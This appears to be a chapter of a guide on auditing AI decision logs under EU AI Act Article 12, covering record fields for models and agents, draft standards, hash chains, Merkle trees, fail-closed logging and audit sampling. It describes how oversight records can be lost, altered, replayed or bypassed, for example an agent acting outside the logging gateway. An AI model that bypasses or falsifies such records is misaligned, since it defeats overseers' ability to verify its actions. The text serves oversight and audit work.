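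Even the start and end times may be less precise than they look. The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. If "each use" in Article 12(3) has that meaning, a single start and end time could cover a whole day of filming at a railway station.

The list is a minimum, so the general duty to log events relevant to risk and monitoring still applies to these systems. But a provider that specified only the four listed items would leave most fields in the lender's record empty.

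### What language models and agents add

When a language model makes the decision, the record must contain all the text the model received. This text is long and much of it is hidden from the user, whereas a scoring model usually receives a fixed set of figures.

Part of that text is the system prompt, the instructions that the organisation places ahead of the user's message. If the lender's chatbot tells an applicant that she needn't mention her overdraft, the system prompt will show whether the lender instructed it to give that advice. Many systems also search a collection of documents and insert the passages they find. The lender should store the passages themselves, because someone may edit the source the next day. The record should also contain earlier messages in the conversation, including any that the software dropped to save space.

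The record needs the sampling settings because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the record omits it, an auditor who re-runs the case and gets a different answer won't know how much variation to expect. The record also needs the exact model version, since a provider may replace the model behind a general name without the lender changing anything.

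For each tool call an agent makes, the record should contain the tool, the request, the response, the time and whose authority the agent was using. If a lender stores its agent's request to a credit bureau but not the bureau's response, an auditor can't tell whether an error was in the bureau's report or in how the agent read it. Any explanation the agent wrote is also worth keeping, although it may not give the real cause of what the agent did.

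Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with several agents. One extracts figures from payslips, another orders the bureau report, a third recommends a decision and a fourth drafts the notice, while an ordinary program applies the cut-off. Three companies run these components, and each keeps an accurate log, but none of the logs contains the decision. The first agent may have left a regular bonus out of its summary, which in effect decided the case, but its log would record only that it had finished reading a payslip.

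The lender can reduce this problem by passing the application number along with every request and having each component record which earlier step supplied its input. The lender also needs contracts that require its suppliers to keep those entries and hand them over. The consumer credit company that Guda and colleagues described had logged its agents' tool use, but nobody could match the logs to cases.

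### Proposed formats

Several researchers have proposed standard formats for such records. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out one with six groups of fields: context and inputs, the logic applied, links to other systems, quality indicators, human intervention, and times.

He also searched four academic databases for existing formats and found more than 25. None combined model outputs, rules, links between systems and oversight information. The closest was the log format of Open Policy Agent, a program that applies written rules. It stores the input, the result and the version of the rules, but nothing about a model's output or a human override. A format for clinical AI meets some of the lender's needs better. It includes the model version and confidence score, and the system built around it logs whether a radiologist signed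 off on a finding or ignored it.

Solozobov's format is the only one that covers all four categories, which is unsurprising because he chose the categories and designed the format to cover them. The survey better supports the more modest claim that an auditor will usually have to combine several logs to reconstruct a decision.

The format has three levels of detail, and the lightest is too light for most audits. Only ten fields are compulsory at every level:

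- the format's version
- the decision's identifier
- the type of decision
- the type of logic
- the output
- whether a person overrode it
- the time
- a sequence number
- a cryptographic link to the previous record
- the level of detail

The list includes neither the inputs nor the model version, so a lender that used the lightest level for its refusals could comply with the format and still be unable to support claim A. The override field would not support claim B either, because it would contain "false" both when a reviewer upheld the model's refusal and when nobody reviewed it. To show that a review took place, the lender would have to record it as a separate human decision, for which the format requires a name or code and a rationale.

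Solozobov tested the format only by estimating, from published speed measurements, whether five designs of tamper-evident log could handle its larger records. He did not deploy the format in an organisation or ask auditors to reconstruct decisions from it.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* compares how well four kinds of system could fill the six groups of fields. Systems that follow written rules could fill five by design, while agents could fill none. Agents may still leave evidence, but the format assumes a single point at which an identifiable system makes the decision, and a group of agents may not have such a point. The paper proposes extensions for agents, but both the scores and the extensions come from analysis, not experiments on working agents.

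*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient under Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise in the exchange between them. The record it proposes includes when authority passed between person and system, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone checked its work, how misunderstandings were corrected and who owned the final decision. For example, if a recruiter treats an "advisory" ranking as the shortlist and never opens the other CVs, a system log would show a correctly calculated ranking but not the recruiter's failure to consider the other candidates.

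The paper illustrates the format with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Neither example tests whether organisations could keep such records or whether auditors would find more failures with them. The Air Canada case is fairly weak support, since an ordinary log of the chatbot's outputs would have captured the wrong advice. The hiring example is stronger, but a recruiter may do much of the relevant work by phone or email, where the AI system can't record it automatically. Article 12 concerns automatic logs, so the legal part of the argument is still open to dispute.

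### Choosing events by risk

An organisation could reasonably object that recording all this for every use of every system would be expensive and intrusive. More data also doesn't necessarily help the auditor. *When is logging sufficient?* (Olegård, Axelsson and Li, 2025), a paper on cyberattacks, points out that conventional logs often contain too much or too little information, and that it is largely unknown which details investigators need.

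Two draft standards deal with this by having organisations use risk to choose which events to log. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), acknowledges that logging costs money and can slow a system down. It requires organisations to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for these choices and explain any limits due to storage or privacy. An auditor can therefore ask why the lender's system doesn't log the calculated reasons, and the lender should be able to show that it considered doing so.

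Under the draft, the events that trigger logging include user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs, signs of bias and human interventions. But according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the log must mainly contain information about errors and how the system handled them. A notice that gives the wrong reasons may involve no such error, because the program may have run exactly as its developers wrote it.

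The European draft, prEN 18229-1, applies the same approach to Article 12. The provider identifies situations that could expose people to harm and uses them to decide how much the system must log. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected doesn't know about it, so a discriminatory refusal of credit should count. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, which is useful for claim B, where the most important event may be a missing review.

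However, CEN defines traceability under Article 12 quite narrowly. The logs must show how the system was functioning in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's model could meet both conditions and still produce a notice with the wrong reasons. A provider that had not identified wrong reasons as a risk could therefore follow the draft and keep too few records to reconstruct a refusal.

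Neither text was final when Smith (2026) reported on them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard had reached its final draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it at that stage on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The European standard went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. In Europe, the international standard is due to be published on 14 June 2027 and the European one on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

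Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), some AI standards can skip the final vote if the comment stage ends in approval, and the comments are then held for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes that route, its gaps could remain in the published standard. The standard would also have to be cited in the EU's Official Journal before providers that follow it could be legally presumed to comply. Digital Policy Alert reports that the related standard on quality management, EN 18286, was cited there on 14 October 2026.

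Under the risk-based method, the lender keeps a full record of every refusal, because a refusal can do serious harm. The record of an approval can be shorter, but it still needs the outcome and a link to the group data for claim C. Neither record needs the applicant's mouse movements. For continuous data such as video, ISO/IEC allows a system to vary its recording rate, for example by recording more often during a cyberattack.

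The weakness of the method is that the organisation chooses the risks and may overlook some. The international draft says that developers cannot fully know what will matter until the system is running. The European draft includes a requirement to keep reassessing which events to log, but later changes can't recover data the system has already discarded. Keeping full records for a small random share of all decisions would give some protection against unforeseen risks. Solozobov's "sampled" level would not do this, because it applies to events that exceed a threshold. An auditor couldn't use those records to estimate an error rate for the other events.

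The lender must also decide how to protect personal data in each record. Solozobov recommends replacing personal inputs with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same code, so an auditor can confirm that a payslip produced later is the one the lender used. But the auditor can't recover the income from the code to run it through the model again. A plain hash also gives little protection to something like an age, because anyone can calculate the codes for every age from 18 to 100 and look for the match. The lender would do better to keep the model's input figures in readable form, with tight limits on access, and hash only large documents whose contents it has already extracted and checked.

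## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

Detailed records are of little use if some decisions are missing or somebody has changed the entries. The lender's software writes the log and its staff export it, so the auditor has to test the export before relying on it. This is necessary even if the auditor trusts the lender, because a full disk or a wrong setting can remove records by accident.

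The PCAOB's AS 1105 applies to audits of US listed companies, but paragraph .10 is equally useful for a loan log. Under that paragraph, an auditor who uses a company's own information as evidence should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. At the lender, testing the information could mean comparing the log with the number of refusals in another system. Testing the controls could mean checking who can delete log entries and whether anyone is alerted when logging stops. Exporting more of the log would not replace these tests, because under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

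Paragraph .10A covers information that the company received from outside and passes on electronically, such as the credit bureau's reports in the lender's files. The auditor should find out how the lender received and stored the reports, and then either check the reports for changes or test the lender's controls over handling them. For a handful of cases, the simplest test is to ask the bureau for its own copies.

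Professional auditors often do too little of this work. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles included deficiencies in testing the accuracy and completeness of company data and other reports. A comment form is the first notice that inspectors send an audit firm about a problem, so the 17% is a share of these notices, not of all audits. Some auditors had picked items to test from a company's list without properly checking that the list was complete.

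### Counting the refusals in another system

To test whether the log is complete, the auditor compares it with a count of the same events from a system that does not get its data from the log. When the invented lender's decision software refuses an application, it writes an entry in the log and separately sends the refusal to an outside email service, which delivers the notice. The email service delivered 12,000 refusal notices in the quarter, but the log contains only 11,820 refusals. If the lender had generated the notices from the log, the totals would have matched even if refusals were missing.

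A breakdown by date shows where the difference arose:

| Period in 2026 | Notices sent | Refusals logged | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 15 February | 6,120 | 6,120 | 0 |
| 16 and 17 February (version change) | 270 | 90 | 180 |
| 18 February to 31 March | 5,610 | 5,610 | 0 |
| Whole quarter | 12,000 | 11,820 | 180 |

If the log had lost 180 refusals at random, only about four of them would have come from those two days, so the change of version is the likely cause. The new software may have written to a file that wasn't connected to the archive for the first day and a half. The auditor still can't assume the loss was an accident, because wrong scores and wrong reasons are most likely during a changeover, so that is when a lender might most want to get rid of the evidence.

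Entry numbers can help show whether missing entries were deleted or never written. If the log numbers its own entries, deleting 180 of them later will leave gaps in the numbering, while entries the software never wrote will leave none. Application numbers are more useful for finding the missing cases, because the lender assigns them when the form arrives, before there is any decision to log. Some missing numbers will belong to applicants who withdrew. The auditor should also look for gaps in time, such as a Monday afternoon with no entries in a log that usually has many at that time.

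Comparing totals would not have been enough, because if the software had also logged 180 other refusals twice, the log would have contained exactly 12,000 entries. The auditor therefore looks for a log entry for each notice, which finds missing records, and a separate notice for each log entry, which finds duplicates and invented entries. When both systems use the application number, a computer can run both checks on every case, so the auditor does not need to sample.

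The same refusal could also be missing from both systems, for example if the software crashed before contacting either. The auditor can also check the credit bureau's invoices, because the lender orders a report before it decides. If the bureau charged for 40,000 reports and the lender can account for only 39,900 applications, the auditor has another 100 cases to ask about.

When two sources disagree, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do what is necessary to resolve the matter and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. The lender may have backups, and copies sometimes survive elsewhere. The email service's copies would show what the 180 applicants were told, but not which reasons the software calculated. Unless the lender finds those reasons, it can't show that the 180 notices met claim A, so they count as deviations. At the quarter's usual rate of one in five, about 36 of the missing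 refusals were also close enough to the cut-off to need a review under claim B, and a sample drawn from the log would include none of them.

The missing refusals could reverse the result for claim C. Suppose the lender approved 580 of a group's 1,000 applicants, or 58%, and 75% of applicants in the most favoured group. The first group's impact ratio is 0.77, so the claim fails. If 50 of that group's refusals are missing from the records, its approval rate appears to be 580 out of 950, or 61%. The ratio then appears to be 0.81, and the claim appears to pass.

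### Hashes and hash chains

Counting records is a poor way to find altered ones. An employee could change a logged score from 914 to 890, taking the case out of the range that needs review, and every total would still match. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable but does not prevent it.

These logs rely on hashes, the same kind of code that Solozobov recommends storing in place of personal inputs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a record of any length into a 256-bit code, and changing 914 to 890 in the record produces a completely different code. SHA-256 is also collision resistant, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same code.

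A hash stored beside each record would give little protection, since whoever changed the record could replace the hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, starts with a string of zeros as h₀ and then calculates

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the evidence for event j, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone alters entry 5,000 of 11,820, hash 5,000 changes, which changes hash 5,001, and so on to the end. A computer can recalculate all of these hashes almost instantly, but the last one will no longer match the value that an auditor noted before the change.

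Kao proves that two different sequences can't end in the same hash unless the hash function fails. For sequences of the same length, the proof works backwards from the end. The final hashes agree, so either the inputs to the last step were the same or two different inputs gave the same hash. If the inputs were the same, the previous hashes agree too, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the sequences differ somewhere, two different inputs must have given the same hash at some step, which collision resistance rules out in practice. Sequences of different lengths need a further assumption about the hash function, so the auditor should record the number of entries with the last hash.

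### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for checking one record. To confirm that entry 17 belongs to a chain of 40,000, the auditor has to work through all the later entries to reach the last hash. A Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs, makes this much quicker. For eight records, the software does the following:

1. It hashes each record, giving h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
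3. It does the same again, giving h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. It hashes those two together, giving a single hash called the root.

Suppose the auditor holds the root and asks for record 3. The lender supplies the record and three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, which together are called an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the record to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the root, record 3 was in the tree in this form.

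Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Fifteen levels of pairing can hold 32,768 records and sixteen can hold 65,536, so a proof for one of the lender's 40,000 applications needs at most sixteen hashes, or 512 bytes. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) found that checking an inclusion proof in a tree of 100,000 records took about four millionths of a second. The auditor sees the other applicants' records only as hashes.

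A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say the auditor has one root from when the log held six records and another from when it held eight. The earlier root was the hash of h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆. The lender supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the auditor does two calculations:

- Hashing h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆ should give the earlier root.
- Hashing h₅₆ with h₇₈ gives h₅₆₇₈, and hashing h₁₂₃₄ with that should give the later root.

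If both roots match, the first six records are the same in both versions and the lender has only added records after them. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, has used Merkle trees this way for years.

### Lodging the root with someone else

None of this helps if only the lender holds the root. The lender could alter record 3, build a new tree and give the auditor the new root, and every proof would still work. The signature wouldn't prevent this, because the lender would sign the new root with its own key. Falsifying the whole quarter's records would take very little computing time, since building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds in Beshane's tests.

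The lender therefore has to give each root to someone it doesn't control, such as the regulator or the auditor, before anyone knows which records will matter. The root is only 32 bytes and contains no readable personal data, so most of the usual objections to handing over data don't apply. The auditor also needs to get the key for checking signatures from an independent source, not from the same export as the records.

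Beshane warns that without an outside witness, an operator could show different versions of the log to different people or leave out recent records before they are sealed into a tree. The operator could also restore an older copy of the whole log, which would pass every internal check because it was once the genuine log.

Records made since the last lodged root are unprotected. If the lender lodges a root at midnight, an employee can change that day's entries until then. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, exported logs from a working system and found that up to several hundred events at a time were not yet covered by a signed root. Lodging a root every hour would shorten the unprotected period to at most an hour and cost the lender almost nothing.

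### What a valid log leaves open

A matching root shows that nobody changed the records after the lender lodged the root, but not that the software recorded the events accurately. If the lender's review system automatically writes "upheld by reviewer" for every close refusal, the root will still match, even with thousands of false entries. In Beshane's system, the software that requests a decision supplies the time and the identities of the model and the user, and nothing checks whether they are correct. A signature on the record proves that somebody used a particular key to sign it, not that the model ran.

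Cryptography also cannot show that the software recorded every event. If the lender's software never logged the 180 refusals, a tree built from the other entries would pass every test described above. The auditor would still have to count the notices to find the gap.

### When a record counts as saved

Software can lose a record that it has apparently written. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory before putting it on the disk, and a crash in between erases it. A program can instead wait until the operating system confirms that the data is on the disk, but this is slower.

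Beshane built a prototype that can either wait for each record to reach the disk or continue without waiting, and that gives the requesting software a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk. On one Apple computer running four threads, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second without waiting, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited after every record, it handled about 242 per second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding threads didn't help, because the prototype wrote one record at a time to keep them in order.

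Even with a hundredfold slowdown, the prototype could record all 40,000 of the lender's applications in under three minutes, at 242 per second. Waiting for the disk would be a problem only for much busier systems, such as a large platform's content moderation. The measurements cover only one component on one machine. Beshane rebuilt the system after an earlier paper reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce, which gives an auditor good reason to ask for measurements from the lender's own system.

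Some widely used logging software doesn't wait for records to be saved. Open Policy Agent, whose log format came closest to Solozobov's requirements, holds its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest ones if the buffer fills. Shaw also cites the operators of a gateway for language models, who reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in production.

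### Systems that refuse to act without a record

A stricter design allows an action only after its record has been saved. Shaw tested this in Oathpost, a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to issue a refund. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers the agent only after the database has saved it. If it can't save the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

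Shaw ran the system 70 times, five times normally and 65 times with one of 13 faults, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. He checked the chain against a separate list of what the requesting program had sent and received, the same method as comparing the lender's log with the email service. In 155,946 requests, he found no answer without a record, no request with two records and no record without a request.

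He then repeated the database crash with the database set to report a record as saved before it had reached the disk. In five runs the chain lost seven decisions that the program had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification, because the lost entries were the newest and every remaining link was intact. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that the separate list can detect a loss that checking the chain alone can't.

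The faults also left records of decisions that never took effect. The chain contained 287 decisions for which the program never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived more than two seconds after the program sent the request, by which time an agent using Oathpost's own software would have stopped waiting. An entry that permits a refund therefore doesn't prove that the agent issued it, so the auditor also needs the payment record.

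At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, roughly 13 of 29 milliseconds. One customer's chain could typically sustain 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Waiting for the disk was a small part of the time spent saving records. Removing that wait raised the chain's limit only from 77 to 96 records per second, because exchanges with the database and other processing took most of the time. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between Oathpost and its database, Oathpost delivered about one decision per second.

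If agents refuse to act when the recorder is down, the service largely stops too. That is tolerable for loan applications, which can wait an hour, but might be dangerous for a system that sends ambulances. Oathpost lets its users choose whether each type of agent stops or continues. If the agent continues, the software on its side writes a note that the action went ahead without a decision. Continuing is the default, so an auditor of a company that uses such a system should check which setting was in force. The notes can also cause double counting. During one type of fault, 65 actions had both a note and a normal record.

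Shaw's tests have limits. He built both the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power cut or a dishonest administrator. The tests also covered only requests that reached Oathpost, and an agent that bypasses Oathpost leaves no record in it.

### Draft internet standards for agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted a standard for agent audit records. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. A "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether to start a working group, did take place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside 40 of the 90 minutes for the proposed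 group's scope and charter. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that much of the discussion wasn't particularly new, since accountability, delegation and privacy had occupied standards groups for decades.

The existing texts are individual drafts. The IETF has not endorsed them, and their authors can change them at any time. A draft architecture on the IETF's website would link what the user wanted, what authority the user delegated, what the system authorised and what the agent did. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format. It first appeared in March and had reached revision 11 by November. According to Shaw, that revision requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements that the log is complete. Such a statement gives the auditor a definite claim to test, but the organisation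 that signs it could still be wrong.

IETF's *Decision Records* (2026), a draft from August, proposes recording decisions themselves, because logs that record only actions can miss them. If an agent receives permission to issue a refund but never issues it, such a log has no entry for the refund, and an auditor can't tell that the permission existed.

The drafts differ on what should happen when recording fails. One requires the system to record that an approval has been used before it lets the action proceed, while another says that tools that only observe an agent should generally let it continue. According to a third draft, which Shaw cites, an auditor can't tell from the records alone whether any relevant actions are missing. For now, a company that wants its suppliers to keep agent records in a particular form has to specify that form in its contracts, along with the system the auditor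 can use to count the actions independently.

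## How many decisions to check

The auditor now has 11,820 logged refusals and time to examine a few hundred at most. To check claim A, that a notice gives the main reasons actually used, the auditor has to compare the notice with the applicant's data, the score and the calculated reasons. The auditor therefore checks a sample and uses probability to draw conclusions about the rest.

### A sample with no deviations

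Before choosing any cases, the auditor sets a tolerable rate and a confidence level. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept. The confidence level is the chance that the sample will contain at least one deviation if the true rate is that high.

Suppose a proportion p of the notices is wrong. A notice picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n notices picked at random are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when p equals the tolerable rate. In general:

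(1 − tolerable rate)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

The next step is to take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − tolerable rate), which is negative and so reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient sample is then:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is about 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 notices. For a tolerable rate of 1%, the result is about 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300.

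Official guidance uses similar numbers. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, gives 60 items as an example of an adequate clean sample for a 5% rate. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), for auditors of US federal agencies, gives 45 items for 90% confidence and 58 for 95%. The formula gives 94.9% for 58 items.

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of 59 is about as informative for 12 million refusals as for 12,000, provided the auditor picks it at random from all of them. According to GAO, population size generally makes little difference unless the sample is more than 10% of the population.

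If 5% or more of the lender's notices were wrong, at least 95% of samples of 59 would include a wrong one. A clean sample of 59 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 600 of the 12,000 notices are wrong, but it doesn't mean that the notices have a 95% chance of being acceptable. Claim A is about "each" notice, and even with a clean sample of 299, more than 100 notices could still be wrong.

The auditor should be wary of borrowing a tolerable rate from financial auditing. The PCAOB suggests 5% or possibly less when financial auditors rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests also provide assurance. It points out that a deviation doesn't necessarily make the accounts wrong, because a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. But a notice with the wrong reasons has already misled an applicant, so 5% is hard to defend for claim A, and a regulator could reasonably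 ask for 1% or less.

### When the sample contains a deviation

One wrong notice is enough to refute claim A as the lender worded it. The auditor may still want to know whether wrong notices are rare, and one deviation makes that harder to establish. The calculation now has to include the probability of finding exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − confidence

The formula includes the factor n because any of the n notices in the sample could be the wrong one. For a 5% tolerable rate and 95% confidence, the smallest sufficient sample is 93 notices. If the auditor checked only 59 notices and found one wrong, they could conclude only that the error rate is no higher than about 7.8%, at the same 95% confidence.

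The PCAOB says that two or more deviations in a sample of 60 items may be too many for a 5% tolerable rate, but its example doesn't cover a single deviation. By the formula, even one is too many at 95% confidence, because a sample of 60 from a population with a 5% deviation rate would contain one or no deviations about 19% of the time.

An auditor who finds one deviation in 59 notices, then checks another 34 and passes the lender if they are all correct, gives the lender a second chance that the formula doesn't allow for. If 5% of notices were wrong, the lender would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. GAO considers it generally inappropriate to enlarge a sample this way unless the auditor planned to in advance. An auditor who expects an occasional deviation should choose 93 notices at the start.

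The cause of a deviation matters as well as the number of deviations. If the wrong notice came from a template that the lender uses for all joint applications, the auditor should look at the other joint applications, whatever the formula gives. If the lender can't find the file for a selected notice, and the auditor has no other way to test it, the PCAOB and GAO would ordinarily count that notice as a deviation. Replacing it with a notice whose file the lender can find would reward poor record-keeping.

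### Adding the missing refusals

These calculations cover only the population the auditor sampled from. The lender sent 12,000 refusal notices, according to the email service's count, but 180 of those refusals were never logged, so no sample from the log could include them.

If a sample of 59 logged refusals contains no wrong notices, it supports an upper limit of about 5% for the logged refusals, or 591 of the 11,820. In the worst case, all 180 missing refusals had wrong notices too, which brings the total to 771, or about 6.4% of the 12,000 refusals. A sample of 299 with no wrong notices lowers the limit for the logged refusals to about 1%, or 118, and adding the 180 missing refusals gives 298, or about 2.5% of the 12,000.

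Checking more of the log can't solve this problem. Even if the auditor checked all 11,820 logged refusals and found nothing wrong, the missing 180 would still be 1.5% of all refusals, so the log alone can't support a 1% rate.

The auditor could instead draw the sample from the email service's list of 12,000 notices. The PCAOB recommends this approach for finding omitted items, such as by sampling shipping documents to look for sales that a company never recorded. A random sample of 59 notices would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the missing refusals. This is a useful safeguard when nobody has compared the two lists, although comparing them finds all 180 missing refusals.

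### Testing an automated control once

Auditors of ordinary software often test far fewer than 59 cases. Suppose the lender's software holds every refusal with a score from 910 to 919 until a reviewer makes an entry. The auditor could submit trial applications that score 909, 910, 919 and 920. If the software holds only the ones that score 910 and 919, the rule works at both limits.

Under AS 2201, the auditor may carry the result of testing an automated control forward to later years, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the original test, called the baseline, if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are still effective and the auditor verifies that the automated control hasn't changed. A reliable list of when the company compiled its programs can help confirm this.

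A program can start to behave differently even if its code doesn't change. If an employee edits a settings table so that reviews start at 915 instead of 910, many refusals will skip review. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts, which stops working once negative amounts appear in the file. The auditor should therefore establish a new baseline from time to time.

Benchmarking works because a program treats like cases alike until someone changes it, and because an auditor can tell from the rule which cases are alike. That is much harder to tell with an AI model. The lender's scoring model does the same arithmetic for every applicant, so an auditor could benchmark the calculation if the lender can prove that the model file is unchanged. But the main reasons for a refusal depend on a combination of many figures, so the auditor has no short list of limits to test.

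Language models vary even more between inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of many requests was to make a model reveal dangerous information. Much of the risk often came from a small number of requests. An auditor who tested a typical request would have learned little about those requests.

The same input can also produce different outputs, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that many requests had an above zero but below 1% chance of producing harmful output. An auditor who ran such a request once would have more than a 99% chance of seeing no harmful output.

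A model's version may also change after the auditor tests it. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when customers can't alter the code, because changes are then unlikely. A lender that rents a language model over the internet can't alter it either, but the vendor can, and may not tell anyone. Unless the records identify the exact version, the auditor can't verify that nothing has changed. *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to audit risks, requires evidence of how a control was applied at relevant times during the period and how consistently, which one test in January can't provide for a model that may have changed in February.

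The auditor can still benchmark the fixed rules around a model, such as the cut-off and the hold for review. For the model's own outputs, TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article for Texas accountants, describes a shift from asking whether a system functions as designed to asking whether its outputs are reliable. The article discusses *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) by COSO, whose framework for internal controls is widely used. Under this guidance, as summarized by the assurance blog UWCISA (2026), companies match their checks to the risk of each use, from redoing all of the AI's work when the risk is high to sampling it when the risk is lower.

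### Choosing the cases

The method of selection determines what the auditor can conclude. The table assumes that the auditor finds no deviations.

| Selection | Example at the lender | What a clean result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59 of the 11,820 logged refusals | Fewer than about 5% of logged refusals have wrong notices | Includes few cases from small groups |
| Stratified | 59 random refusals from each model version | The same conclusion for each version separately | Needs more cases, and the auditor must weight the results |
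| Risk-directed | Refusals from the changeover, or ones that led to complaints | The notices checked were correct | Gives no rate for the other notices |
| Every record | A computer compares all logged reasons with the notices | No logged refusal failed that particular check | Misses errors that the check can't detect, and unlogged cases |

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the population into groups and picks cases at random from each. The lender used two model versions for about half the quarter each, so a single random sample of 59 refusals would contain roughly 30 from each version. If all 30 notices for a version are clean, they support an upper limit of only about 9.5% on its error rate. To support a 5% limit for both versions, the auditor needs 59 refusals from each, or 118 in total.

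Stratifying also helps with small groups in which errors are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the logged refusals went to applicants with short credit histories. A random sample of 59 would include only about five of them. The auditor could instead check 100 refusals from this group and 100 from the other 10,820. If 20 notices in the first sample and two in the second are wrong, the auditor has to apply each sample's error rate to its whole group. This gives about 200 wrong notices among the short histories and 216 among the others, or 3.5% of the logged refusals. The combined sample's error rate, 22 out of 200 or 11%, would be too high an estimate because the sample overrepresents applicants with short histories.

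Risk-directed selection is the quickest way to find errors if the auditor has a good idea of where they are. At the lender, the 90 logged refusals from the two days of the changeover are an obvious choice. One wrong notice among them would refute claim A. If all 90 notices were correct, the auditor would have learned nothing definite about March.

The auditor can combine these methods. The PCAOB says auditors should individually examine any items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and treat the others as a separate population. The lender's auditor could check all 90 changeover refusals and then take a random sample from the other 11,730. The auditor should choose the random numbers only after the lender has supplied the full list, so that nobody at the lender can predict which files will be checked and tidy them up first.

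### Testing every record

Because the records are electronic, a computer can run some checks on all of them. For claim B, that a person reviews each close refusal before it goes out, the computer can compare the times of the review and the notice in every logged case. This removes the risk that a sample misses the deviations. But the PCAOB warns that an auditor who examines every item can still miss an error, either by using the wrong procedure or by failing to recognise the error. For example, the times don't show whether the reviewer read the file. For claim A, the computer can confirm that every notice matches the reasons in the log, but not that the software calculated the right reasons.

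The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) set rules for financial auditors who use "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the analysis of electronic information with software tools. The PCAOB says the rules apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company that reports by calendar year, they first apply to 2026. They neither require auditors to use such tools nor deal specifically with AI, but they address two questions that also arise when an auditor analyses a whole log of AI decisions.

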